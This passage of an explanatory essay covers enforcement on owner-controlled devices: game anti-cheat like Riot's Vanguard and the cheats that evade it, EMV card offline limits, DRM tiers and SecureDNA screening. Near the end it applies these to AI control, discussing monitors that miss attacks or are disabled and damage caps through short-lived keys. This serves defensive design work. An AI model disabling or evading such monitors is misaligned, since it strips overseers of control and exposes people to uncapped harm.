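The plan for phones goes well beyond Communication Safety, because neither a child nor a parent could override a block. Mistakes would therefore do more harm than they do with a warning. Instead of dismissing an unnecessary message every few weeks, a child would lose an innocent picture, such as a holiday photo from the beach. Adults who hadn't proved their age would have the same problem.

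A teenager could also avoid the filter by using an old phone without it or borrowing one from an adult who has passed the age check. When Britain introduced age checks for pornography in 2025, one provider of VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, reported that downloads rose 1,800 percent within a month. Changing a phone's camera software is harder than installing a VPN, so the filter may work better than those age checks did, especially for younger children.

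The filter probably has to be part of the operating system to cover the camera and every app. Abelson and colleagues consider the operating system the most dangerous place for a scanner, because software there can access everything on the phone, and a bug could expose all of it. TechRadar's *The UK's on-device scanning plan is a threat to enterprise environments* argues that a company's administrators couldn't inspect or control such a filter on work phones, and that it might interfere with the attestation they use to check those phones.

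A filter that blocks pictures without reporting them is much less intrusive than the system Apple proposed in 2021. But its classifier would run on adults' phones as well as children's and examine every picture. A later government could ask for the classifier's results, and none of the three principles rules that out.

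## Anti-cheat software in online games

For about twenty years, game companies have put software on players' computers to catch cheats, and some players have paid other companies to defeat it. The University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* points out that, unlike in the fight against viruses, the computer's user wants the attack to succeed.

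*Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studied 80 websites that sell cheats to players in Europe and North America. From the sites' traffic and typical online sales rates, it estimates 30,000 to 174,000 buyers a month and revenue of $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. Cheats cost $10 to $240 a month, and many sites have customer reviews and a page listing which cheats currently work. Cheating in games is legal in most countries, though some game companies have won copyright cases against sellers.

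Two kinds of cheat dominate shooting games. A wallhack shows opponents through walls, and an aimbot aims the player's weapon.

### What the game server can do

The safest place for a check is the company's server. In most competitive games, the server keeps the official version of the match, and the player's computer only sends requests, such as a request to move or fire. If an altered copy of the game reports unlimited ammunition or a jump across the map, the server ignores it. This meets Anderson's first two requirements, since every request goes through the server and players can't change the server's software.

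A game server can't detect who or what chose a legal move. In *League of Legends*, a team battle game from Riot Games, most cheaters use scripts that dodge and attack with perfect timing. Phillip Koskinas of Riot's anti-cheat team, writing as mirageofpenguins, reported in */dev* in April 2024 that players with scripts won about 80 percent of their ranked games. As many as 1 in 15 games had a script user or a bot, an account that a program plays by itself.

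Servers can also make wallhacks less useful by withholding opponents' positions. Chamberlain, who led anti-cheat work on Riot's shooter *Valorant*, describes building such a system, called Fog of War. The first version drew a line from each player's viewpoint to the centre of each opponent and sent the opponent's position only if nothing blocked the line. This failed when an opponent's shoulder was visible but their centre wasn't, so people suddenly appeared at corners. Drawing ten lines per opponent worked better but was too slow. The final version uses a precomputed table of which parts of the map are visible from which others. It takes less than 2 percent of the server's working time, compared with half for the first prototype.

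The server still has to send positions slightly early, because data takes time to arrive. It treats a moving opponent as larger than they are, by a distance

*d* = *v* × *t*

where *v* is the opponent's speed and *t* is a little longer than the expected delay. With invented figures of 5 metres a second and 0.2 seconds, the server reveals an opponent who is still a metre from the corner. A wallhack then gives a fifth of a second's warning, which is valuable in a game that depends on reaction time.

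### Looking for cheats in how people play

Cheats that make only moves the game allows may still leave traces in a player's aim. Zhang, Sun and Qian (2026), in *XGuardian*, looked for these traces in recordings of *Counter-Strike 2* matches. For each kill, their system calculates the speed, acceleration and changes of direction of the player's aim over about 1.5 seconds. One model evaluates each kill, and another combines the results to classify whether the player cheated in that match.

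The best of six test runs had a reported recall of 90.7 percent and a false positive rate of 4.1 percent. Both figures are averages over cheaters and honest players, weighted by the size of each group, so the recall figure is the share of all players that the system judged correctly. A program that cleared everybody would have scored about 94 percent on that measure, because about 94 percent of the players in that run were honest. The reported accuracy and precision suggest that the system caught about 100 of the 108 cheaters and wrongly flagged about 160 of the 1,711 honest players.

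Those error rates are far too high for automatic bans. Riot says about 0.7 percent of its ranked PC matches have a cheater. With ten players in a match, that is roughly 7 cheaters among 10,000 players, and a system with those error rates would flag more than 900 honest players along with them. A person therefore has to watch the recordings, though *XGuardian* saves time by marking the suspicious moments.

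*Identify As A Human Does* (2024) notes that some cheaters hide by playing cautiously or switching their cheats on and off. Zhang, Sun and Qian reply that a cheater who imitates normal play perfectly gains nothing. In their tests, they caught 18 of 22 cheaters whose aim was close to the honest average on at least one measure. Their argument seems weaker for a poor player who cheats to pass for a good one, because every game has honest players who are that good. Riot's statistical detection for *Valorant* mostly catches cheaters who make no effort to hide.

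### Checks on the player's computer

Because the server misses so much, many companies also inspect the player's computer. An ordinary program relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to learn about the rest of the machine, and a cheat inside the kernel can give it false information. Many anti-cheat systems therefore include a driver, a program that runs in the kernel itself.

Collins and colleagues tested the protection on 11 games with 14 experiments, such as altering a game's files or trying to read its memory. They also followed the sellers' status pages for 37 days. These are the results for five of the games:

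| Game | Protection on the player's computer | Average share of time that cheats worked |
|---|---|---|
| *Valorant* | Driver that starts with the computer | 50% |
| *Fortnite* | Drivers that start with the game | 70% |
| *Overwatch 2* | Ordinary program | 74% |
| *Counter-Strike 2* | Ordinary program | 86% |
| *Battlefield 1* | Very little | 98% |

Across all 11 games, stronger protection correlated positively with cheat prices (0.948) and negatively with the share of time that cheats worked (−0.765). A game's popularity was almost unrelated to the price. Eleven games is a small sample, and the sellers decided what to report as working. Still, the higher prices are consistent with good protection making cheats harder to write. *Overwatch 2* did well without a driver, so a driver isn't the only way to get this effect. Collins and colleagues found cheats on sale for every game, even without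 counting those that need special hardware.

### How Vanguard works

The driver that protects *Valorant* belongs to Vanguard, which Riot introduced in 2020 and extended to *League of Legends* in 2024. In its original form, it works like this:

1. The driver starts with Windows. It blocks other drivers with known flaws, because cheats use those flaws to enter the kernel. If it started only with the game, a cheat could get in first and hide.
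2. When the player opens a game, an ordinary program asks the driver whether everything is in order. A player who has switched the driver off must restart the computer first.
3. If the answer is satisfactory, the player's computer receives a session. The game server refuses any connection without one.
4. During play, the driver protects the game's memory and watches for tampering. Riot can send extra checks to players it considers risky.
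5. When Vanguard detects a cheat, Riot often waits before banning the account. An immediate ban would let the cheat's developer change one thing at a time until the bans stopped.

Riot's power over the computer's owner comes from the third step, because ranked matches against other *Valorant* players exist only on Riot's servers. By contrast, somebody who loses access to a hosted AI model may be able to download a similar one.

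Banning an account does little by itself to stop a cheater, because the games are free and a ready-made *League of Legends* account cost about $2 in 2024. Riot also bans hardware. Many PCs have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component with a permanent key that identifies it, and a player whose hardware is banned may have to replace the chip or the whole processor. Riot once let cheaters return if they wrote an apology by hand, but banned 91 percent of them again within six months.

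Vanguard seems to have reduced cheating considerably in *League of Legends*. By August 2024, 1 in 200 ranked games had a script user, according to mirageofpenguins' */dev* retrospective. The earlier figure of 1 in 15 isn't directly comparable because it included bots. Cheaters lasted fewer than 10 games before a ban, down from more than 45, and the time bots spent in games fell from over a million hours a day to under 5,000.

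All of these figures come from Riot and count only the cheaters it found, so the 0.7 percent for June 2026 is a minimum. Nobody outside the company can say how many cheaters it misses.

Anti-cheat software also needs constant updates. Koskinas's *Vanguard hits new 'Bans-Per-Second' record* (January 2025) reports that when Riot stopped releasing them over the holidays, cheaters briefly got into 10 percent of ranked *Valorant* games in Brazil. After the updates resumed, the worldwide figure fell back below 1 percent.

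### Cheats on separate hardware

As Vanguard made it harder to run cheats on the gaming PC, some players moved them to a second computer. A card in the gaming PC copies the game's memory to the other machine by direct memory access (DMA), which bypasses the processor. Vanguard can't inspect the second computer, so its driver can only look for the card, which may be disguised as an ordinary device.

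The best defence is a component called the IOMMU, which controls what memory an add-on device may read. But in 2025, Riot discovered that some motherboards reported this protection as active during startup when it wasn't. Mohamed, of Riot's anti-cheat team, explains that a cheat could use those first seconds to enter the computer and hide. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025) confirmed the flaw, and four large manufacturers released fixes. Riot began requiring players whose accounts or machines had suspicious features to update their motherboard's firmware before they could play *Valorant*, and said it might extend the rule to everyone in the top ranks.

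This case is awkward for remote attestation because the manufacturer's mistake caused the false report, and even an honest owner would have passed it on.

In May 2026, Riot went further and made many of the cards unusable for cheating in *Valorant*. IBTimes UK's *Valorant Cheaters Furious After Riot Blocks $6,000 Hardware Used For Hacks* reports that these set-ups cost up to $6,000 and the update started an argument about how much control a game should have over a player's PC. Riot replied that it had targeted devices sold for cheating and that normal gaming hardware was safe, according to GameRiv's *VALORANT Vanguard Update Turns Expensive Cheating Hardware Into “$6K Paperweights”*.

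### Letting Windows keep watch

On 24 June 2026, Riot began letting some players run Vanguard only while a Riot game is open. Koskinas explains in *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space* that this became possible because Windows can now record every driver it loads, even when Vanguard isn't running.

The record depends on a running hash in the TPM. In simplified form, when Windows loads driver number *i*, the TPM replaces its stored value *h* with a new one:

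*h*ᵢ = Hash(*h*ᵢ₋₁, driverᵢ)

Software can add to this chain but can't remove anything from it, so if a cheat deletes a driver from the list that Vanguard later reads, the list no longer produces the value stored in the TPM.

The computer must also have several other protections switched on. Secure Boot checks that the software that starts Windows has an approved signature, the IOMMU guards against DMA cards, and another Windows feature checks code before it runs in the kernel. About 34 percent of players' machines already qualified in June, and about 3 percent lacked the necessary hardware. The rest needed new settings or a newer version of Windows.

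The new mode is optional for most people, and it resolves one of the main complaints about Vanguard, that it starts with the computer even when nobody plans to play. It also makes Riot more dependent on Microsoft and the hardware makers, whose protections can fail, as those on the motherboards did.

### Cheats that read the screen

These checks do little against a cheat that works from the screen image. Such a cheat uses a vision model to find opponents, then moves the mouse or fires for the player. *Detecting Aimbot Cheaters in MOGs* (2026) notes that it never touches the game's memory. Withholding data about hidden opponents doesn't help either, because the cheat needs only what the player is allowed to see.

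Simple versions run as a program on the gaming PC, and Koskinas says Riot catches most of them quickly. Versions that use separate hardware are harder to detect. If another device analyses the picture and supplies the mouse movements, the PC may register only an ordinary display and mouse. Software on the PC can look for oddities in the input, but otherwise the company has to judge from how the person plays, which involves the uncertainties described above.

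Games consoles have the same weakness, although their makers lock them down far more tightly than a PC. Chavez writes in *Vanguard x VALORANT* that DMA cheating is virtually nonexistent on consoles. Console cheaters instead use adapters that make a mouse look like a controller, which gives them both the mouse's precision and the game's aiming help for controller users. Riot had no data on this before it released *Valorant* on consoles, so its staff cheated in internal matches to produce some.

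AI coding tools have also made cheats easier to write. Riot now finds more cheats than ever, many with only one user. Koskinas says Vanguard handles this by looking for the ways cheats enter the kernel, which are fewer than the cheats themselves. This doesn't help against a cheat that reads the screen and never enters the kernel.

### What honest players put up with

A driver in the kernel could read almost anything on the computer. In *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*, Dorner and Klausner (2024) compared four anti-cheat systems with rootkits, a kind of malware that hides deep in the operating system. According to *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025), the pair found clear similarities in Vanguard and its rival FACEIT AC, which start when the computer does, defend themselves aggressively and scan other programs. The review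 also cites a legal analysis by Greidanus, who found that most games' privacy policies describe anti-cheat software only vaguely and don't mention that it runs in the kernel or might take screenshots. According to PC Gamer, Riot told players in 2024 that Vanguard may capture the game but doesn't capture the whole screen.

Riot says its Vanguard driver isn't there to collect data, since an ordinary program can already see everything Riot needs and the driver makes no network connections of its own. That is a reasonable answer on privacy, because ordinary programs can read most people's documents too. But a bug in a driver can crash the whole computer or open it to attackers. Riot also keeps much of Vanguard secret from cheaters, which makes it hard for honest owners to check the software.

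Anti-cheat software has a mixed effect on security. *Watching the Watchers* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025) ranks anti-cheat systems among the best software defences and finds that they often block dangerous drivers that criminals also use. It also finds that Vanguard suppresses part of Windows' kernel protection so that it can set its own traps.

When Riot brought Vanguard to *League of Legends*, some players said it had broken their computers. *League of Legends Devs Say Anti-Cheat Isn't Bricking PCs* (Garcia, 2024) reports that Riot denied this and said fewer than 0.03 percent of players had reported problems. A few players had problems after changing their startup settings to meet Riot's requirements. In 2020, Vanguard had blocked a keyboard lighting driver because cheaters were exploiting it. In 2026, Notebookcheck reported that Vanguard had stopped someone from playing *Deadlock*,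 another company's game.

Riot planned for a faulty driver. If Vanguard's driver fails to finish starting, it stays off the next time the computer boots. The computer should then start normally, but the player can't join a match.

Linux users can't play at all, because they can change the kernel freely and Riot says it has no adequate way to check what they have changed. The exclusion affected few players. Riot had never officially supported Linux, and it counted just over 800 Linux users of *League of Legends* on the day before its 2024 announcement.

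Some honest players also get banned. Riot says fewer than 1 in 10,000 Vanguard bans in *League of Legends* were false, but that figure excludes bans involving stolen accounts or second-hand hardware that a previous owner had used to cheat. In *Valorant*, Riot eventually reverses 4 percent of cheating bans because the account had been stolen. Riot had issued 3.6 million cheating bans in that game over four years, so if that rate held throughout, about 144,000 of them hit stolen accounts.

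### How much cheating is tolerable

Vanguard counts as restraint under the secret-switch test from the first section, because a player who could secretly turn it off would mainly harm the other players. But those players are under the same restraint, so someone who dislikes having Vanguard on their own computer may still be glad that their opponents have it. Anyone who finds this arrangement unacceptable can uninstall Vanguard and give up the game.

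Riot Games' *VALORANT Anti-Cheat* set the goal in 2020 that most players should "rarely, if ever, encounter a cheater", but Riot never promised to stop all cheating. If 0.7 percent of matches have a cheater and matches are independent, a player has about an even chance of meeting one over 100 ranked matches. If 1 in 15 matches had a cheater, the player would have the same chance after ten. At the lower rate, frequent players will still meet cheaters, but seldom enough that most of their results reflect skill.

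The same tolerance lets Riot delay its bans. In 2024, the median *Valorant* cheater completed six games before a ban. Some of that delay was deliberate, because Riot accepted a few spoiled matches to keep its detection methods secret for longer. In 2025, Riot announced that it would refund the ranking points players had lost to a cheater once it banned that cheater. Players don't get their time back, and they get nothing if Riot never finds the cheater, but the refund makes the delay much easier to justify. Leaving a known cheater in play would be reckless if a single match could do lasting harm.

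## Payment cards and paid video

Banks, like game companies, accept that some cheating will succeed. They design payment cards to limit the loss from each theft to an amount somebody can repay. Film services also put secrets on customers' devices and expect some to leak, but one stolen copy of a film can reach any number of people.

### How a chip card pays

The magnetic stripe on older cards held the same data for every purchase, so anyone who read it could make a working copy. Chip cards follow a standard called EMV, after its founders Europay, Mastercard and Visa. The bank that issues the card puts a secret key in the chip and keeps the same key itself. Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Attacks on Modern Card Payments*, describe how a contactless purchase works. In simplified form:

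1. The shop's terminal sends the card the amount and a nonce.
2. The card adds one to its transaction counter. From the secret key *K* and the counter, it calculates a session key that it will use only for this purchase.
3. With the session key, the card calculates a cryptogram, a short code that depends on the details of the purchase.
4. The terminal can't check the cryptogram, because it doesn't have the key. It forwards everything to the bank through the payment network.
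5. The bank checks the cryptogram, runs its own fraud detection and approves or refuses the purchase.

The second and third steps come to

session key = Derive(*K*, counter)

cryptogram = Code(session key, amount, nonce, counter)

A thief who records one cryptogram therefore can't use it to pay a different amount. Reusing it for the same amount should fail too, because the counter would be out of date. But the standard leaves that check to the banks, and in experiments that Hofmeier and colleagues cite, many banks accepted out-of-order counters.

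Laboratories can sometimes extract a key from a card's chip, and card makers keep adding defences. Hofmeier and colleagues doubt that a thief would gain much from this, since a thief who has the card can already spend with it. Each card also has its own key, so a stolen key gives access to only one account. Card owners have even less reason to attack the chip, because any purchases would be charged to their own account. The chip is therefore mostly protection by the secret-switch test from the first section.

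EMV is far from Anderson's ideal of a mechanism small enough to test completely, since its contactless specification runs to more than 2,500 pages. Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo's *The EMV Standard* (2020) used a computer model of the protocol to find numerous flaws, including one that let a thief make large Visa contactless purchases without the PIN. Shops could fix these flaws by updating their terminals' software, without anyone replacing a card. Mastercard blocked a related attack by adding a check to its network but left the underlying weakness in place, and researchers later used that weakness in another attack.

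### Purchases without the bank

Shops sometimes have to take payments when they can't reach the bank. Many cards can also sign data with a second key, and the terminal can check this signature by itself. The signature shows that the card is genuine, but it doesn't show whether the account has money in it or whether the card has been reported stolen.

EMVCo's *EMV 4.4 Book 3 Application Specification* (2022), from the consortium that maintains the standard, limits the risk with three checks at the terminal:

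- **Amount.** Purchases at or above a "floor limit" should go to the bank. The terminal can add the card's previous purchase there to the new one, so that a thief can't split a large purchase into small ones.
- **Chance.** The terminal sends some smaller purchases to the bank at random, and does so more often as the amount approaches the floor limit.
- **Count.** The terminal works out how many purchases the card has made since it last reached the bank. Above a lower limit, the next purchase should go online. If the terminal has no connection, it can keep accepting purchases up to a second, higher limit.

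The card can overrule the terminal in the cautious direction, by insisting on an online check or refusing the purchase.

EMV Connection's *Merchant Processing during Communication Disruption* (2016) covers purchases made when a payment terminal loses its connection. The terminal may approve a purchase (fail open) if the amount is below both the shop's limit and the card's, and should otherwise decline it (fail closed).

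Suppose the limits are 100 euros per purchase and five purchases before an online check. The most a thief can spend without the bank is then

100 euros × 5 = 500 euros per card

Random checks reduce the expected loss further. Suppose the owner has reported the theft, and terminals send half of all purchases just under 100 euros to the bank. The thief has a 50 percent chance of completing the first purchase offline, a 25 percent chance of also completing the second, and so on. The expected loss is

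100 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125) ≈ 97 euros

This works only while the terminals have a connection. If they don't, the 500-euro cap still holds.

The cap applies only between online checks. If the owner hasn't noticed the theft, the bank may approve the sixth purchase, and the count starts again. The cap also depends on the chip, because the terminal reads the count from the card. A counterfeit card with a key extracted from a genuine one could report a false count.

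Britain had a similar rule for contactless cards, but it limited purchases made without a PIN rather than those made without contacting the bank. Lewis Silkin's *FCA consults on removing contactless payment limit* (2025) gives the limits as £100 per tap, with a PIN required after £300 or five taps. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), removed them on 19 March 2026, according to FStech's *FCA contactless limit removal takes effect*. Banks can now set their own limits if they have strong fraud controls.

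### Phones that imitate cards

A bank's secrets are less safe on a phone than on a chip card, because the phone's owner or malware can take over the operating system. Apple Pay keeps its payment data in a separate tamper-resistant chip. *Understanding the Role of Host Card Emulation in Mobile Wallets* (Pandy, Crowe and Russell, 2016) describes the alternative that Google used at the time, in which ordinary software on the phone imitates a card.

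The master secret stays in protected hardware on a server. The server sends the phone a substitute for the card number, called a token, and a few limited-use keys. Mastercard's version used each key for a single purchase. The phone can pay with these keys offline, and the server supplies more when the phone reconnects. The keys expire quickly, and the payment company can restrict a token to certain shops, amounts or countries.

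If a phone holds five single-use keys and the bank limits each purchase to 100 euros, a thief who copies all five can again spend at most 500 euros. This version of the cap doesn't need a counter protected from the phone's owner. Only the server can provide new keys, and the bank can refuse used ones. Storing more keys lets the phone go longer without a connection but gives a thief more to steal.

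Wallet providers add other protections. EMVCo, which calls the consumer's device a "more vulnerable" environment, evaluates components such as trusted execution environments and attestation. Android Pay and Samsung Pay also blocked phones whose owners had taken full control of the operating system, even if they had done so for harmless reasons.

### Blocking the card and paying for the loss

A bank can revoke a stolen card by changing its own records, without touching the card. The thief's next online purchase then fails. Only purchases that never reach the bank can still succeed, up to the offline limits.

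Revocation works less well when the card has been copied into a phone wallet. Anwar, Hussain and Raza's *In Wallet We Trust* examines how banks delegate authority to these wallets. Their presentation, Khwarizmi Lab's *Human-in-the-loop for Secure Digital Wallet Transactions* (2024), reports that a compromised wallet could keep paying after the owner locked the card. Replacing the card didn't necessarily help, because the system can add the new card to the wallet automatically. This saves honest customers from entering the new card on every device, but it means that a bank has to revoke everything it derived from a card as well as the card itself.

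Before anyone reports a theft, the bank has to spot it from the pattern of purchases. Two payments within minutes in distant cities are an obvious sign. Most cases are less clear, and Hofmeier and colleagues point out that refusing honest customers can cost a bank more than the fraud it prevents. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs 2 euros in lost business and goodwill. For a purchase of 100 euros with probability *p* of fraud, refusing is worthwhile only if

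100*p* > 2(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above about 2 percent. A bank that follows this rule will knowingly approve some purchases with a 1 percent chance of fraud.

Liability rules determine who pays for a wrongly approved payment. Zammit and Savona, of the law firm WH Partners, explain that under existing EU rules the payer's bank generally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment, unless the customer was grossly negligent. The EU's new Payment Services Regulation keeps the duty to refund, according to the law firm Freshfields, though banks may delay some refunds for up to 15 business days. British customers must also get their money back after unauthorised fraud. A shop that accepts a purchase offline takes the risk that the bank will later decline it. These rules put much of the cost on the businesses that set the limits and run the checks, which gives those businesses a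 reason to do both well.

### What card fraud costs

British card fraud came to £594.9 million in 2025, or about 5.7p for every £100 spent, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). Banks stopped another £1.33 billion of fraud. The average case cost £158, down from £410 in 2015, and banks gave refunds in almost all cases.

| Type of card fraud in the UK | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
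| Counterfeit cards | £36.9m | £4.7m |
| Lost and stolen cards | £96.3m | £109.8m |
| Card details used remotely, mostly online | £432.3m | £423.5m |
| Accounts opened or taken over with stolen details | £40.0m | £54.0m |
| Cards stolen in the post | £12.5m | £2.8m |
| Total | £618.1m | £594.9m |

The chip has worked as intended against counterfeiting, which fell by 87 percent in nine years. Criminals mostly use the remaining fake cards in countries that still accept magnetic stripes. But total card fraud barely changed, because a customer who types a card number into a website doesn't use the chip. Banks now often ask for a one-time passcode as well, and criminals trick people into revealing it. Some then use the passcode to add the victim's card to their own phone wallet, so the bank issues new payment keys to the thief.

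Contactless fraud, including fraud on payments by phone, was £46.8 million, a small part of the total given how widely contactless is used. The FCA's *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits* cites Barclays research in which almost 95 percent of eligible purchases in shops were contactless.

The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) reports that payment fraud of all kinds in the European Economic Area reached €4.2 billion in 2024, about 0.002 percent of the value of transactions. Card fraud accounted for €1.3 billion of that, up 29 percent in a year, according to FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024*.

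Refunds are less certain when a criminal persuades the victim to send the money. In the European figures, users bore about 85 percent of the losses on bank transfers. In Britain, victims of such scams lost £576.4 million in 2025 and got back £354.3 million. The payment system can much more easily limit what a thief does with a stolen card than what an owner does voluntarily.

### Better pictures for better-protected devices

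A film service has a harder problem than a bank, because it has to show customers the film without letting them keep a copy. Services usually use digital rights management (DRM), software and hardware that let a device play a film only on the seller's terms. DRM is restraint under the secret-switch test, since a customer who could turn it off would lose nothing by doing so.

Widevine, the main DRM system on Android, belongs to Google. The service sends the film in encrypted form, and a licence server supplies the keys to a decryption program on the device. What happens next depends on the device's security level:

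| | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the device decrypts and processes the video | In a trusted execution environment (TEE) | In ordinary software |
| Best picture | High or ultra-high definition | Below high definition |

*Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (2022) explains that the lower level serves older phones and phones that Widevine has locked because somebody tampered with them. Android doesn't use Level 2. *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems* (2023) adds that Level 1 extends the check on the phone's startup software to the components that carry the picture securely.

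A service can enforce these levels by encrypting the video at each picture quality with a different key and withholding the keys for higher qualities from weaker devices. Customers with old phones can still watch, while anyone who breaks the software protection gets a less valuable copy. People who modify their phones for reasons other than copying films also get the poorer picture.

The software level has failed in practice. *Looney Tunes* (2021), a study of music streaming, cites security researchers who reported breaking it and a piracy group that claimed to be copying films and series from Amazon Prime and Netflix. Hardware protection is stronger, but it can't stop someone from filming the screen, much as anti-cheat software can't stop a second device from reading the picture.

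An unprotected copy of a film plays on any device without a key from the licence server, and anyone who downloads it can pass it on at no cost. The service can refuse keys to the device that leaked the film, but this protects only the films that device hasn't received yet.

### Why one leak matters more for a film

Suppose a million people have a certain card and a million people stream a certain film, and one person in 100,000 breaks the protection. That makes about ten successful attacks on each. With the limits from the earlier example, the cards can lose at most

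10 × 500 = 5,000 euros

between online checks. For the film, the number that matters is the chance of at least one leak. If the attacks are independent, this is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995 percent

If engineers make both systems ten times harder to break, the expected card loss falls by 90 percent, to 500 euros, but the film still has a 63 percent chance of leaking. That chance falls below 10 percent only if they make the video system a hundred times harder to break.

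Real attacks are correlated, because a flaw in one phone model affects everyone who owns it. A shared flaw could expose thousands of cards at once and multiply the bank's loss. With the film, once one owner has used the flaw to share a good copy, further exploits by other owners make little difference.

A bank can also refund a customer within days, but nobody can recall a film from every computer that has it. Still, the film company can't lose more money than the film would have earned. If most of those earnings come soon after release, protection that delays the first good pirated copy by a month may pay for itself. Film companies can therefore reasonably use protection that they expect to fail.

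### Which kind of loss an AI failure resembles

As with a film, a single theft of an AI model can't be undone. The loss may be worse, because strangers can use the model to harm people who had no part in the sale. But a large model may spread more slowly, since running it takes expensive hardware and a film needs only a screen. The model's value to a thief falls as better open models appear, so delaying the theft is useful here too. Developers could copy the film companies' tiers by sending only weaker models to poorly protected machines.

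A missed attack, meaning a harmful request or action that a monitor fails to stop, can resemble either card fraud or video piracy. If an agent pays a false invoice for 80 euros, the company can absorb the loss as a bank would. If the agent publishes patients' medical records, other people can copy them forever. An operator can make some failures recoverable by giving agents spending limits, backing up the files they edit and delaying messages that they can't take back.

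Capping the damage an agent can do is harder than capping spending on a card, because every purchase has a known amount, while a shell command doesn't indicate how much damage it could do. The same command might delete a holiday photo or a hospital's appointment system, depending on the folder. The cap therefore has to come from limits on what the agent can access.

A disabled monitor is most like a stolen card that nobody has reported. The damage can grow until the next check, so a short-lived key helps here too. Suppose an agent needs a new key every hour to use a hosted model, and the provider issues one only after verifying that the monitor is running. If the agent can take 20 actions an hour and none can cost more than 100 euros, an hour without the monitor costs at most 2,000 euros. This limit doesn't hold if any of those actions could release something that people can copy, because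 the first release might do all the damage. It also doesn't hold for an open-weight model on the owner's machine, which needs no key.

Banks also have an advantage in choosing their limits. Britain alone had 3.78 million cases of card fraud in 2025, and customers notice strange purchases on their statements, so a bank soon learns whether a limit is too generous. An operator that sets limits for rare, severe attacks has few cases to learn from and may never hear about the attacks it missed.

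## Screening built into DNA synthesizers and 3D printers

Nobody can take back a dangerous virus once it has spread, so governments worry about DNA synthesizers, machines that build DNA to a customer's design. The design is a sequence of letters, each standing for one of the four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, that make up DNA. Laboratories have long ordered such DNA online from specialist companies, but they can now buy a benchtop synthesizer and make their own. 3D printers pose a related problem on a smaller scale, because they can make gun parts as well as toys and artificial limbs. New York and California passed laws in 2026 that could eventually require printers to block the printing of gun parts.

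### Why companies screen orders

Gammack, whose company makes DNA, describes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* how such companies screen orders by comparing each one with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A match doesn't prove bad intent, since vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses.

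Much of this screening is voluntary. It costs money and delays orders, and Gammack points out that a company may win customers by skipping it. Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

Even that would leave a large gap. Suppose exactly 80 percent of suppliers screen, they catch every dangerous order, and somebody sends the same dangerous order to five suppliers at random. The chance that at least one of the five doesn't screen is

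1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent

Refusing the order therefore isn't enough. Reporting it to the authorities works much better, because the chance that at least one of the five suppliers screens is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97 percent. This assumes the buyer doesn't know which suppliers screen, an uncertainty Sentinel Bio wants policies to preserve.

A laboratory that makes DNA on its own benchtop synthesizer does not order it from a company, so no company sees the sequence and nobody outside the laboratory has a reason to ask what it is for.

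### Where the check can go

| | Hazard list in the machine | Remote screening service | Checks on the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Every sequence | Every sequence | The laboratory, at the time of sale |
| Without a connection | Works | Gives no answer | Unaffected |
| New threats | Every machine needs an update | The service updates one list | Makes no difference |
| Secrecy of the list | The owner may extract it | The list stays with the service | Needs no list |
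| Laboratory's privacy | Sequences stay in the laboratory | The service must hide them from itself | The buyer reveals its identity and purpose |
| Main weakness | The owner can alter the check | The owner can make the machine skip it | The machine may change hands |

Checking the buyer is the only one of these measures that still works if someone alters the machine. But it doesn't distinguish a vaccine project from a dangerous one in the same laboratory, and it doesn't cover new employees or later owners. It works best combined with a check on each sequence.

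Storing the list in the machine is risky because a list of dangerous sequences, unlike an ordinary blocklist, would itself be useful to an attacker. The maker could seal it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), but a laboratory has the machine to itself for years, and the physical attacks on TEEs described earlier needed less than $1,000 of equipment.

### How SecureDNA hides the list and the order

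An international group of biologists and cryptographers launched SecureDNA, a free screening service, in late 2022. Its designers compare it with the software that stops office printers from copying banknotes, but point out three differences. New viruses appear far more often than new currencies. A criminal gains nothing by extracting the details that identify a banknote from a printer, but could misuse information about biological threats. And a customer's DNA sequence may be a valuable trade secret, so the service shouldn't read it.

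Comparing ordinary hashes wouldn't keep the list secret, because genomes are public. Anyone who had the hashes could compare them with hashes of published sequences. SecureDNA therefore makes its fingerprints with a secret key *k*, which it splits among several servers. In simplified form, with three key servers, a check works like this:

1. The machine, or a program at a DNA company, divides the sequence into overlapping pieces. For each piece *x*, it calculates a hash *H*(*x*).
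2. It blinds the hash by raising it to a random power *r*, which it keeps to itself. It sends the result, *H*(*x*)^*r*, to the key servers. To them, this looks like a random number.
3. Each key server has one share of the key, *k*₁, *k*₂ or *k*₃, and the shares add up to *k*. Each raises the blinded hash to the power of its own share and sends back the answer.
4. The machine multiplies the three answers together and removes the blinding by raising the result to the power 1/*r*. This leaves *H*(*x*)^*k*.
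5. The machine sends *H*(*x*)^*k* to the hazard database, which stores *H*(*h*)^*k* for every dangerous sequence *h* on the list. If two values are equal, the piece is on the list.
6. The database returns the result, and the machine makes the DNA or refuses. A laboratory with permission to work on a particular hazard can present an exemption token.

The third and fourth steps work because multiplying powers adds their exponents:

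*H*(*x*)^(*rk*₁) × *H*(*x*)^(*rk*₂) × *H*(*x*)^(*rk*₃) = *H*(*x*)^(*rk*)

The calculation uses a special number system in which raising a number to a power is easy but working out the power from the result is practically impossible, so neither the machine nor any single key server ever obtains *k*. The actual system can use threshold secret sharing, as in Apple's photo scanner, so that it keeps working when a key server is down.

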